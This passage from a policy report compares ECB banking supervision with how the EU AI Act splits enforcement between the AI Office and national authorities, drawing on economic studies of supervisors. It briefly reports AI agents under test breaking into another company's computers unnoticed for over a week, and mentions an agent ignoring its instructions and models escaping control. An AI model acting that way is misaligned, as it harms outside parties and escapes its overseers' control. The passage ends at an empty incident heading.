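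The disagreement has little effect on ordinary work, because the EU and German courts both accept that the ECB supervises large banks directly and national supervisors handle small ones. It would matter if the ECB began taking over the supervision of many small banks. The EU courts would see this as the ECB taking back its own tasks, while the German court would see it as a move into an area that belongs to the member states, and might object.

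This dispute is unlikely to arise over AI models. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and no other article assigns part of that work to national authorities. Disputes are more likely over whether the AI Office or a national authority should supervise a product.

### Which court reviews a shared decision

When a national supervisor prepares a decision and the ECB takes it, an investor who objects might want to challenge both the preparatory work and the final decision. The Court of Justice addressed this in the Fininvest case (C-219/17), which concerned the Italian politician Silvio Berlusconi and his holding company.

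Fininvest owned about 30% of the financial group Mediolanum. In 2014, after Berlusconi's conviction for tax fraud, the Bank of Italy ordered the sale of most of the stake because he no longer met the reputation test for large shareholders. Italy's highest administrative court annulled the order in 2016. By then a merger had turned the stake into shares in the group's bank, so the Bank of Italy opened a new assessment and proposed that the ECB oppose the holding. The ECB did so in October 2016.

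Berlusconi and Fininvest challenged the ECB's decision in the EU's General Court. They also went back to the Italian court, arguing that the Bank of Italy's proposal ignored that court's earlier judgment. In December 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that national courts could not review the proposal. The ECB alone had the power to decide and the proposal did not bind it, so only the EU courts could review the process, including any mistakes by the Bank of Italy. National courts can still review a national authority's act when it binds the EU institution.

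The rule prevents two courts from reaching opposite conclusions about one decision. It also means that EU judges must examine work done by national officials under national law. In Fininvest's case, the Court of Justice annulled the ECB's decision in 2024, nearly eight years after the ECB had taken it.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is a trained program, such as OpenAI's GPT models. A system is a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the result as a hybrid in which the Commission supervises models and member states enforce most of the rules for systems. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems after they reach the market and can demand documents and impose fines.

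The original AI Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, makes that power exclusive and extends it to cases where different companies in the same group developed the system and the model. It also puts the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

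| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose AI model | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| A system that a developer, or a company in its group, builds on its own model | The AI Office, with exceptions |
| A system within a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |
| A system that another company builds on the developer's model | A national authority |
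| An unrelated company's use of any of these systems | A national authority |

The exceptions cover systems in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. National authorities also keep responsibility for certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. In these areas the European Parliament and Council preferred supervisors with specialist knowledge of the sector to a single supervisor for the whole company.

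Under the amendment, a frontier AI developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model now deals mostly with one authority, the AI Office, for both the chatbot and the model. The AI Office can connect a fault in the chatbot with a weakness in the model, much as a joint supervisory team can connect a subsidiary's losses with the parent bank's decisions.

The work is still divided when one company builds the model and another builds the product. For example, a Spanish firm might use an American developer's model in a tool that ranks job applicants. From December 2027, when the main duties for such tools begin to apply, a Spanish authority would investigate if the tool seemed to discriminate against older people. The authority might suspect that the model is the cause, but it could not inspect the model. If it cannot get the information it needs, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days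 to supply whatever the Office considers relevant. *Building a centralised national AI authority*, interface's policy paper on Poland's plans, points out that there is no clear guidance on how the two levels would run an investigation together.

National authorities can also ask the AI Office to look into a system the Office supervises. They must name the company, describe the facts and give good reasons for suspecting a breach. The AI Office then has up to four months to agree to act or explain why it will not. A national bank supervisor with a similar concern could raise it with the coordinator the same day.

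### The AI Board and the Scientific Panel

The European AI Board somewhat resembles the ECB's Supervisory Board because it has one representative from each member state, but its role is much weaker. As Marcelin explains, it coordinates national authorities and gives advice. It does not vote on whether the Commission should fine a developer or order it to change a model. The AI Office attends its meetings as an observer.

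This lets the AI Office act without first winning over a majority of national representatives, and governments cannot use a vote to protect their own AI companies. But national authorities have less reason to study a developer closely when they have no part in the decision.

Technical advice comes mainly from the Scientific Panel, a group of experts whom the Commission selects and who must be independent of any AI provider. Article 90 of the Act lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

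The panel gives people outside the Commission a formal way to raise an alarm, which matters because independent researchers may discover a dangerous capability first. The panel cannot demand documents from a company, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and the Commission can appoint panel members to test a model on its behalf. The experts depend on public research and on what the Commission obtains for them, whereas members of a joint supervisory team routinely receive a bank's confidential reports.

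### No standing joint teams

The AI Act creates nothing like a joint supervisory team. No law requires the AI Office to assign a permanent group of its own and national officials, with a named leader and a yearly plan, to supervise OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The European Parliament and Council added some shared work for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The Office can ask a national authority to carry out an inspection in that authority's country, and it can appoint national experts or investigators if their employer agrees. It must share the findings with the national authorities concerned. But these arrangements are for particular tasks, and they cover AI systems, not the models themselves. Officials who join for one investigation do not gain the knowledge of a company that a bank's supervisory team builds over several years.

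EU lawmakers have already used the alternative elsewhere. Under a 2024 EU regulation, the new European anti-money-laundering authority leads joint supervisory teams through a coordinator from its own staff. A 2025 EU regulation covers joint examination teams for technology companies that banks and insurers rely on, and national authorities nominate members for these teams too. The companies they oversee include Google's cloud business, so some national officials may soon know part of a frontier AI developer's group quite well.

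### Two national designs

Whether joint teams would help with AI depends on what national authorities could contribute. Many of these authorities are barely in place. Member states had to name them by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. Of the 19 countries that had chosen or proposed a design by early 2026, interface counts 17 whose designs split the work between several existing regulators. France planned to involve 14 regulators.

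Spain was early to set up a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, in 2023, but the country still divides enforcement among seven bodies, including the data protection agency and the central bank. AESIA had about 30 staff in mid-2025. This design uses regulators who already know their industries, but technical staff who understand AI may be spread thinly among them.

Poland planned to put all AI supervision in one new commission. Its digital ministry argued that the country had too few AI specialists for several regulators to compete for. The first proposal gave the commission 100 staff and 448 million złoty (about €105 million) over ten years. The finance ministry objected to the cost, and the draft of February 2026 reduced this to 70 staff by 2027 and 278 million złoty. It also placed the staff inside the digital ministry, whose director general would control personnel matters. The commission would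 include representatives of the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators to retain their knowledge of particular sectors.

Norway's experience with financial supervision suggests that specialist knowledge may be important. When Norway assigned the same examiners to both banks and insurers, the loss of specialist knowledge outweighed the gain in consistency. The Polish plan might avoid that loss, but representatives who attend meetings know less about daily practice than staff who inspect companies.

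Poland's design would be simpler for a joint team, because the AI Office could ask one authority for a specialist instead of finding out which of seven or 14 bodies employed the right person. But neither country designed its authority to understand frontier developers. Both authorities concentrate on AI systems in use, and the Polish commission's remit excludes general-purpose models.

### What national authorities could add

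When the ECB gained its supervisory authority in 2014, national supervisors had most of the knowledge about the banks. National market surveillance authorities generally know no more about frontier AI developers than the AI Office does, and often know less. They do not have decades of files on these companies, and most of the leading developers have their headquarters and research staff outside the EU. If the EU copied the ECB's joint supervisory teams in full, the teams would therefore have little national knowledge to draw on.

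France is one exception. It has a home-grown developer, Mistral, and French officials are better placed than most to get to know it, although they may also be more inclined to protect it. Data protection authorities are another exception, because they have dealt with developers for longer than the new AI authorities have. Italy's authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data in 2023, and Ireland's oversees several American companies that run their European business from Dublin. These authorities know how the companies respond to official questions and what they have disclosed about their training data, but they have had much less reason to study whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon.

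National authorities may learn more about what happens after a model's release, because they will receive complaints and reports of serious incidents involving systems that other companies have built on it. A single report that an AI customer-service agent ignored its instructions might look like one company's mistake. Similar reports from Spain, Poland and Sweden, all involving products built on the same model, would suggest a fault in the model. Somebody has to put those reports together, and a team dedicated to the model's developer would be a natural choice.

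Staff are also worth sharing. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in early 2026, but that included people working on research, policy and international affairs. If the AI Office and 27 countries all recruit from the same small group of specialists, each may end up with too few to examine a frontier model properly. A joint team would let a country with two good evaluators lend one to the AI Office and get that person back with experience of a leading developer. Drawing on research into financial supervision, interface makes a similar case for concentrating scarce staff, though within a single country.

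The AI Office could probably set up such a team without a new law, since the Commission already borrows national officials for fixed periods. A sensible first team would be smaller than the teams that supervise banks, with an AI Office leader, mostly AI Office staff and a few national specialists chosen for their skills. The European auditors' findings on bank supervision suggest that the AI Office should agree in advance how much of the specialists' time it will get, and should have a formal say in selecting and appraising them. Otherwise, it could be responsible for supervising a developer while another authority decided who was available to do the work.

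## When central supervision works better: theory and evidence

A national bank supervisor works for one country, so it has little reason to consider the losses that foreign lenders and taxpayers may bear when a bank fails. A central supervisor considers losses wherever they fall, but it is further from the bank and may know less about its borrowers and the local economy. Economists have modelled this trade-off and tested parts of it with American and German data. They have fairly strong evidence that central supervisors are stricter, but weaker evidence on whether central supervision makes banks safer, especially when the central supervisor depends on national staff for information, as the ECB does.

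### Losses that fall abroad

*Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union* (Colliard, 2013) models a supervisor who inspects a bank, learns how likely its loans are to succeed, and either forces the bank to sell them or lets it keep them. A sale makes sense when the chance of success is below a threshold, which depends on whose gains and losses the supervisor takes into account.

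Suppose a bank has lent €100 million. It borrowed half of this at home and half abroad, at 4% interest. A forced sale would raise €60 million. If the bank carries on and the loans succeed, they are worth €120 million to everyone involved, including €52 million for the foreign lenders. If they fail, nobody gets anything. The two supervisors would order a sale when the chance of success is below these thresholds:

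Central supervisor: 60 / 120 = 50%

National supervisor: 30 / (120 − 52) = 44%

The national supervisor counts only the half of the sale proceeds that goes to home lenders and leaves out what the bank owes abroad, so a bank whose loans had a 47% chance of success would survive a national inspection but not a central one. If 80% of the funding came from abroad, the national threshold would drop to about 33%.

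The model supports the ECB's cross-border test for significance more than its size test. Both the benefits and the drawbacks of central supervision grow with a bank's size, so size alone doesn't determine whether central supervision is better. Risk alone doesn't either, because even a lenient national supervisor would close a hopeless bank. Central supervision makes a difference for banks weak enough that the central supervisor would act but the national one would not.

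Beck and Wagner (2016) add a second condition. Countries gain more from pooling supervision when a bank failure would cost them similar amounts. If the costs differ a lot, a common supervisor will be too strict for some countries and too lenient for others.

There is some evidence that cooperation helps. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2023), in *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, studied agreements between supervisors in 93 countries and found that cooperation generally made banks more stable. The effect was larger for smaller global banks, and where supervisors were stringent and well informed. In an earlier version covering 4,278 country pairs from 1995 to 2013, they found that countries with more to gain from cooperating were more likely to do so, and did so sooner and more closely. That fits the theory, but it also means the benefits might be smaller for countries that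 have chosen not to cooperate. Most such agreements are also between equals, which is very different from handing decisions to a body like the ECB.

### How a stricter centre can end up with less information

*Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) examines what happens when a central authority makes the decisions but national supervisors still inspect the banks. In the model, banks take too much risk because depositors or taxpayers bear part of the loss if a bank fails, and banks with little capital of their own take the most risk.

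The national supervisor chooses how hard to inspect. Inspection takes effort and succeeds only some of the time. If the supervisor discovers that a bank's loans are too risky, it can try to take over the bank and make its lending safer. A takeover also has drawbacks, such as damage to the supervisor's reputation or the loss of a national champion, so the supervisor tolerates somewhat more risk than it would like. Each bank then decides whether to meet the supervisor's standard or ignore it and hope to escape notice.

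Now a central authority makes the decisions. It sets a stricter standard than the national supervisor would, because it is less averse to takeovers or more averse to bank failures. The national supervisor passes on everything it finds, but it still decides how hard to look.

A bank with 15% capital shows how this works. In the numerical example that Carletti and colleagues use, a bank that lends €1, including *k* of its own capital, and whose loans succeed with probability *q*, has an expected profit of:

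*q* × (2.5 − 1.5*q* − (1 − *k*))

Safer loans succeed more often but pay less. With *k* = 0.15, profit is highest at *q* = 0.55, so the bank would like its loans to have a 55% chance of success. It will accept a stricter standard only if the risk of a takeover is large enough. The rule that follows from the profit formula is that the bank complies when

((required *q* − preferred *q*) / preferred *q*)² ≤ chance of a takeover

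In this example, only one attempted takeover in five succeeds, because banks can lobby or go to court. The first and last columns of the table use the paper's figures, and the middle column applies the same formulas to a smaller disagreement.

| | National supervisor decides | Slightly stricter centre | Much stricter centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a takeover to whoever decides, per €100 lent | €25.00 | €22.00 | €12.64 |
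| Chance of success required of the example bank | 56.7% | 59.2% | 68.5% |
| Its expected profit per €100 lent if it complies | €45.33 | €45.11 | €42.65 |
| Its expected profit if it ignores the standard | €45.00 | €44.92 | €45.24 |
| Chance that an inspection reveals a bank's risks | 4.1% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Share of banks that ignore the standard | 8.8% | 12.6% | 35.2% |
| Average chance of success across all banks | 66.90% | 66.96% | 66.78% |

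The slightly stricter centre gets what it wants. Some banks stop complying, but they are weak banks that the national supervisor also wants to catch, so the national supervisor inspects more. The example bank makes its lending safer.

The much stricter centre gets less information and riskier banks. It would take over a bank with 30% capital if it found the bank breaking the standard, because the takeover would be worth about €18 per €100 lent and cost the centre less than €13. The same takeover costs the national supervisor €25, so the national supervisor would rather not find that bank at all. Since it can't tell which kind of bank it will find before it inspects, it inspects all banks less. The example bank would now comply only if it faced at least a 6% chance of a takeover, which would require a 30% chance of a revealing inspection. The actual chance is 1.5%, so the bank ignores the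 standard.

Average risk hardly changes in the example because most banks hold enough capital to lend fairly safely anyway, but inspections and compliance change far more. A worse outcome is also possible with the same figures, in which the national supervisor stops inspecting. Carletti and colleagues show that the central supervisor would then do better to return decision-making power to the national supervisor.

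The result also holds in a second example, where takeovers cost both supervisors the same but the centre gives more weight to bank failures, as it would if it counted harm abroad. The chance of a revealing inspection falls from 3.7% to 3.1%, and the share of banks that ignore the standard rises from 11% to 29%. Cross-border harm is the usual reason for centralising supervision, but taking it into account can weaken supervision if the inspectors still think nationally.

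Carletti and colleagues regard joint supervisory teams with mixed staff, inspections led by ECB staff and the ECB's power to take over the supervision of smaller banks as ways to bring national supervisors closer to the ECB's aims. The staffing of joint teams is therefore more than an administrative matter. They offer no data on whether these measures are enough, and their figures are illustrations rather than estimates for real banks.

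### Banks that hide more from a strict supervisor

In Colliard's model, the central authority can inspect banks itself, so it does not have to rely on a reluctant national supervisor. But a bank can spend money to make inspections less effective, for example by making its business more complex, lobbying, or hiring former supervisors. It is willing to spend more when it has more to fear from the inspector.

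A lenient national supervisor therefore has an advantage because banks hide less from it. It may be best for the national supervisor to do some inspections and the central supervisor to do others. Once an inspection has succeeded, the central supervisor would always prefer to make the decision itself, but if banks knew it would make every decision, fewer inspections would succeed.

Colliard also finds that supervision changes how international banks become. Foreign investors are reluctant to lend to a bank whose supervisor ignores their losses, so the bank has few foreign creditors and its supervision appears to be a purely national matter. Central supervision would attract foreign lenders, and their exposure would then make central supervision necessary. The ECB's cross-border test is based only on a bank's past activity, so it can miss this effect. However, in *Multinational Banks and Supranational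 Supervision*, Calzolari, Colliard and Loranth find that central supervision increases monitoring but can sometimes discourage banks from expanding abroad at all.

### State and federal examiners in the United States

A simple comparison of supervisors would be misleading, because strict supervisors often get the troubled banks and banks can sometimes choose a lenient supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using an American rule under which state and federal examiners take turns examining the same bank every 12 or 18 months. Because the turns followed a fixed schedule, federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

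Federal and state examiners both gave banks a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, covering capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners raised ratings more often, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits.

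The rotation shows convincingly that federal examiners were tougher, but not, by itself, that they were right to be. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues compared states and found that those with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures and costlier ones. Leniency towards a bank also predicted its later distress. This suggests that the state examiners were too soft, but lenient states may also have differed from strict ones in other ways.

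Agarwal and colleagues found that unemployment in the state explained more of state examiners' leniency than any other factor. They found no evidence that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State agencies also had less money and fewer skilled staff.

The sample covers only banks that were in good condition at their last examination, and most of them were small. In one of its two groups, the average bank had assets of only $95 million in 1996, so the study provides little evidence about large international banks. A letter from the professional association of state bank supervisors, commenting on an early version, shows that two of the four researchers then worked at Federal Reserve banks, which belong to one of the federal agencies in the comparison (CSBS 2012).

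Other American evidence favours supervisors who are close to the bank. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) explains that local examiners can pick up "soft information" that is often missing from accounts, though banks may also win them over. Colliard reports that Gopalan, Kalda and Manela tested this with the field offices of a federal supervisor and found that banks further from their field office borrowed more and took more risk. The two American studies are compatible because the supervisor was the same in this one and only the distance varied. A federal examiner may be stricter than a state one and still do better work from nearby.

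### German banks before and after the move to the ECB

The best evidence on the ECB comes from Germany. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, studied 43 banks there that used their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. In 2014 the ECB took over direct supervision of 29 of them, while German supervisors kept the other 14. Using quarterly data from 2008 to 2017, the researchers compared what the two groups reported about loans to the same company. If the company became riskier, that should have affected both groups' reports alike.

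The main measure was the risk weight, which determines how much of a loan counts when a supervisor calculates required capital. After the move, risk weights at the ECB's banks rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to the other group. At the average risk weight beforehand, and with a capital requirement of 10.5%, that increase would raise the capital required for a €100 million loan from about €4.9 million to €5.7 million. Actual loan losses did not change relative to the other group, so the increase probably came from stricter supervision rather than riskier lending.

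German supervisors had apparently favoured the large banks. Before the ECB took over their supervision, these banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrower, even though they lost more on those loans. The difference disappeared under the ECB.

Haselmann and colleagues also checked whether size could explain the results. Among banks too small for ECB supervision, those with more than €15 billion in assets showed no similar increase compared with those below. Among ECB-supervised banks of similar size, risk weights rose more where the supervisory team included fewer Germans. This last result is relevant to Carletti's model because it suggests that national staff still affect the outcome after the ECB takes charge.

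But the ECB seems to have lost some information. One measure of how well a bank's model separates defaulting borrowers from other borrowers fell slightly at the larger banks, from 0.634 to 0.614, and rose at the smaller banks, from 0.518 to 0.585. This is only suggestive evidence that local supervisors have an advantage, because the larger banks' models were still better after the change and the measure describes the banks' models rather than the supervisors' own knowledge.

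The American and German studies give different explanations for why local supervisors are lenient. In Germany, supervisors treated struggling banks no better than healthy ones, so Haselmann and colleagues doubt that concern for the local economy was the reason. They think large banks' influence over their supervisors is a more likely explanation. Neither study observed the supervisors' motives directly, and a small American bank may have much less influence than a large German one.

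### Less lending to risky companies

Stricter supervision has drawbacks. After the change, banks under ECB supervision cut lending to the same company by 10.3% relative to banks that stayed under German supervision, and the cut was larger for risky borrowers. Companies that had borrowed entirely from the ECB-supervised banks had about 8–10% less debt and 2.5% fewer employees than companies that had borrowed entirely from the German-supervised ones. Colliard cites a study by Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes that also found that banks in the new system cut lending to strengthen their capital.

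These figures compare two groups of banks that compete for the same customers. Total lending by the German banks under ECB supervision stayed roughly constant while the smaller banks expanded, so some of the 10.3% is business that moved to banks with a more lenient supervisor. Haselmann and colleagues leave open whether this made the financial system safer. A small bank is easier to close than a large one, but it may be worse at managing risky loans.

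The study also can't separate the effect of central supervision from that of everything else that was new in 2014. The ECB was a new supervisor that had to establish its reputation soon after a crisis, and a new national supervisor in the same position might also have been strict.

### How far the conditions fit AI

Harm from a frontier AI model can cross borders even more easily than a bank's losses. Suppose releasing a model would bring €200 million in profits and wages to the developer's home country and cause an expected €800 million of damage, spread evenly across the EU's population. A home country with 15% of that population would bear €120 million of the damage. It would still gain €80 million overall, so its own authority would have reason to allow the release, while a central authority that counted all the damage would stop it.

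The benefits cross borders too. If customers in the rest of the EU stood to gain €700 million from the model, the central authority should allow it after all. A country with no developer and few users might want to block a model that is good for Europe as a whole. Central supervision makes sense in both cases because the central authority counts more of the effects. It won't always be stricter than a national supervisor.

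Beck and Wagner's condition that countries face similar costs probably holds for the most serious risks. Portugal has about as much reason as Finland to prevent a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Countries may differ more over an AI system that selects job applicants or assesses welfare claims. The AI Act's split between models and products roughly follows this distinction.

The usual argument for local supervision, that national authorities know the firms better, is weak for now because few of them know frontier developers well. The EU therefore gave up little information by centralising the oversight of models.

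Carletti's problem is also smaller for AI models than for banks, because the AI Office can demand information from a developer without going through a national authority. The problem could return for products built on those models. If a French authority received complaints about a tool built on a Mistral model, it might investigate less eagerly if it expected the AI Office to respond by restricting the model than if it could settle the matter itself. This is an inference from the model of bank supervision, and the AI Act has not been in force long enough to test it.

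Colliard's point about hiding applies more directly. Developers have many ways to make themselves harder to examine, and a stricter AI Office would give them more reason to do so. There is no lenient national inspector of models to balance this, but the AI Office's informal compliance dialogues may serve a similar purpose if developers are more open in them. The AI Office would then have to be careful about how often it penalized developers based on what it learned there.

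### National champions

The strongest argument from banking for central AI supervision is that governments protect their most important companies. The German data suggest that large banks still received favourable treatment shortly before the ECB took over. A government with one promising AI developer might be at least as protective, especially if it saw the company as important for defence or economic independence.

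Central supervision helps because a company that matters greatly to one country usually matters less to the whole union. The ECB oversees more than a hundred banking groups from 21 countries, so treating one leniently would annoy the others' home countries. The EU has very few frontier developers, so the Commission as well as the French government may see Mistral as a champion, and the Commission may be reluctant to restrict it while American and Chinese competitors move ahead. In that case, even without direct political pressure, moving AI supervision to the Commission would do less to prevent favouritism than moving bank supervision to the ECB did.

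### Questions the banking data cannot answer

Researchers could compare bank supervisors because banks report in a common format, supervisors rate them on a common scale, and borrowers eventually repay or default. No comparable data exist for AI developers, and a year without a serious incident is weak evidence that a model was safe. A study of frontier developers would also have perhaps half a dozen companies, whereas Haselmann and colleagues had only 43 banks but tens of thousands of borrowers.

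The EU therefore can't use the banking estimates to predict how much stricter the AI Office will be than a national authority, how much information it will miss, or how much useful AI development its strictness might discourage.

The AI Office could start collecting better evidence cheaply by occasionally asking two teams, one of its own staff and one of national experts, to assess the same developer separately and record their conclusions before comparing them. Even a few of these assessments would show whether the teams notice different problems and whether one is regularly more lenient, though it would take much longer to find out which team was right.

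## Finding out what the firm knows

A supervisor can act only on risks it knows about, and the firm usually knows first. Economists call this gap information asymmetry and distinguish hidden facts, such as a bank's largest borrower being about to default, from hidden actions, such as the bank relaxing its lending standards once the inspectors have left. Supervisors can uncover many hidden facts by asking for documents. Hidden actions are harder to catch because a report that was true when the bank sent it may be wrong a month later.

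AI developers can hide both what they know and what they do. A developer may know of a worrying test result that it hasn't published, or may turn off a safeguard to speed up an experiment. It may also not know what its own model is doing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI didn't realise for more than a week. Bank supervisors have good methods for getting information out of a firm, but these help much less when the firm doesn't have the information.

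### Reports, requests and comparisons

Banks in the euro area file reports, most of them quarterly, on their capital, loans, losses and largest borrowers. They all use the same forms and definitions, so computers can check the figures and flag unusual ones, but the forms cover only the risks their designers thought of.

For anything else, supervisors can ask. Article 10 of the SSM Regulation lets the ECB demand whatever information it needs from a bank, its staff and the companies it outsources work to, even if they have a duty of secrecy. A supervisor worried about a bank's exposure to tourism might ask for a list of its hotel loans, then the files on the ten largest, then the board minutes that discuss them. The weakness of this method is that supervisors have to suspect something before they know what to ask for.

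Comparing banks helps a supervisor decide where to look. If four banks expect 3% of their hotel loans to default and a fifth expects 1%, the fifth may have better customers or be too optimistic. The supervisor can ask for an explanation without knowing the true figure. But comparison won't reveal a mistake that all the banks make. In *Ten years of Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM)*, a speech given as governor of the Bank of France, Villeroy de Galhau (2024) calls comparison an important input but wants expert judgment of each bank to remain at the core of supervision.

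In a stress test, the supervisor describes an imaginary recession and each bank calculates what it would lose. In 2014, national supervisors and the ECB checked these estimates against their own benchmarks and made banks redo figures that looked too favourable.

In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) are sceptical about how much supervisors can see with such tools. The financial system is so complex that supervisors can monitor only a small part of it, and separate authorities often can't share their data. Before the 2008 crisis, nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit, where much of the danger lay. The paper also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. For example, a bank that knows which ratio its supervisor watches will manage that ratio.

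### The 2014 asset quality review

The law required the ECB to examine its future banks before it began supervising them in November 2014. It started with an asset quality review, which checked whether the banks' loans and other assets were worth the values stated in their accounts, and combined this with a stress test. The ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014) covers 130 banks with €22 trillion in assets, or 81.6% of banking assets in the participating countries.

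National authorities put together a team for each bank, including outside auditors and property appraisers. They kept out the bank's own auditor and its day-to-day supervisor, who might have defended their earlier work. The teams focused on the riskier business and selected over 800 portfolios that made up 57% of the banks' risk-weighted assets. They analysed more than 119,000 borrowers and revalued about 170,000 pieces of collateral, such as buildings. They also built 765 models of their own to check how much money banks had set aside for losses on groups of similar loans. More than 6,000 people worked on the review at its peak.

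The teams' corrections came to €47.5 billion, including €12 billion at Italian banks and €7.6 billion at Greek ones. Applying the same definition in every country also added €135.9 billion to the banks' non-performing exposures, which are mostly loans that borrowers have stopped repaying or probably can't repay in full.

To pass the stress test, a bank needed capital of at least 5.5% of its risk-weighted assets throughout an imaginary three-year downturn. It also needed at least 8% after the asset review and under the official economic forecast. Twenty-five banks fell short, by a total of €24.6 billion. More than half of that shortfall was found only because the teams had checked the accounts first. If supervisors had run the stress test on the banks' own accounts, the shortfall would have been only €11.2 billion. Correcting the value of the assets added €10.7 billion, and using what the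 teams had learned about the loans to predict later losses added another €2.7 billion.

Monte dei Paschi di Siena, one of the banks weakened by the poorly vetted takeovers of 2007, started with a capital ratio of 10.2%, which looked comfortable. The asset review reduced this to 7.0%, and the hypothetical downturn reduced it further to −0.1%, so losses would have used up all the bank's capital.

Accounting rules often allow several methods, and the ECB applied a cautious one to every bank, so many of the accounts it corrected had complied with the rules. The €47.5 billion in corrections therefore does not measure how much banks had lied. The review may also have helped before it produced any results. The participating banks raised €57.1 billion in capital between January and September 2014, presumably in part because they knew the ECB was about to examine them.

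### Checking the banks' own risk models

A bank that uses its own model to calculate risk weights has a reason to prefer an optimistic one, because lower loss forecasts reduce the capital it needs. The models are so complex that outsiders struggle to tell whether a low forecast reflects an optimistic model or good lending.

The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes a five-year review of banks' internal models. Supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and found over 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of them serious. Correcting the models raised the risk-weighted assets they covered by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a capital requirement of 10.5%, the banks would need about €29 billion more capital.

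Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) described the €275 billion as risk that banks had been underreporting. The ECB was milder about the banks' motives, attributing some of the deficiencies to unclear rules or differences in how countries had interpreted them. It let banks keep using their models, in many cases with restrictions.

The restrictions fell most notably on models for loans to large companies and other borrowers that rarely default. Banks had seen so few of these defaults that some couldn't find representative data, and a few estimates weren't based on actual losses at all. The ECB imposed safety margins on many of these models. The Basel Committee went further and stopped letting banks estimate their own losses on some types of loan where defaults are rare. An AI developer estimating the chance that its model will cause a disaster has even fewer past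 cases to go on.

### How banks shape what supervisors see

The ECB's model review did not establish whether banks had knowingly understated risks. Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested this in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using German banks that began switching from fixed risk weights to their own models in 2007. The banks switched one portfolio at a time, so the researchers could compare loans under both systems. Default rates for loans under the new system were about 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models had predicted. The error could have been honest, but the banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests their loan officers knew about risks that the official figures left out.

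In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos compared banks' risk estimates for large loans that several banks had made jointly to the same company. The estimates should have been similar, but banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, which made their capital ratios look better. A supervisor that has every bank's figures can make the same comparison.

*Stressed Banks?*, by Abbassi and colleagues, found hidden actions as well, using detailed data on German banks' holdings. The ECB announced its asset quality review in October 2013 and valued assets as they stood on 31 December, which gave banks about two months to prepare. Banks under review cut their holdings of risky securities after the announcement and bought risky securities again when the review was over. Their accounts could be accurate on 31 December and still give a misleading picture of how they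 normally did business. The banks did not rebuild their risky lending in the same way, probably because loans are harder to sell and buy back.

All three studies mainly covered large banks under experienced supervisors who already received detailed data. If banks could mislead those supervisors about something as familiar as a company loan, AI developers could probably mislead theirs about much less familiar risks.

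### What AI developers must disclose

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training process, training data and test results. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

Banks send their supervisor standard reports without being asked, whereas an AI developer has to give the AI Office its documentation only on request. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, narrows this difference. Signatories agree to give the AI Office a safety report on each systemic-risk model by the time they release it. But each developer writes its own report and chooses most of the tests, so the reports may be hard to compare.

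Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer for its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. This power is somewhat narrower than the ECB's because it covers only information needed to check compliance with the Act. But the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is so broad that most safety questions should qualify.

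The AI Office sent its first requests to developers on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, it assumed they had already checked whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared the documents and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels matter because they don't depend on what the developer's management chooses to disclose.

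The duty to report serious incidents is the closest thing the Act has to an alert system. Its definition covers harm such as deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in at another technology company might not qualify. The code of practice also includes serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to report them. The five days begin only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so reporting depends on the developer noticing its model's involvement.

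### The July 2026 incident

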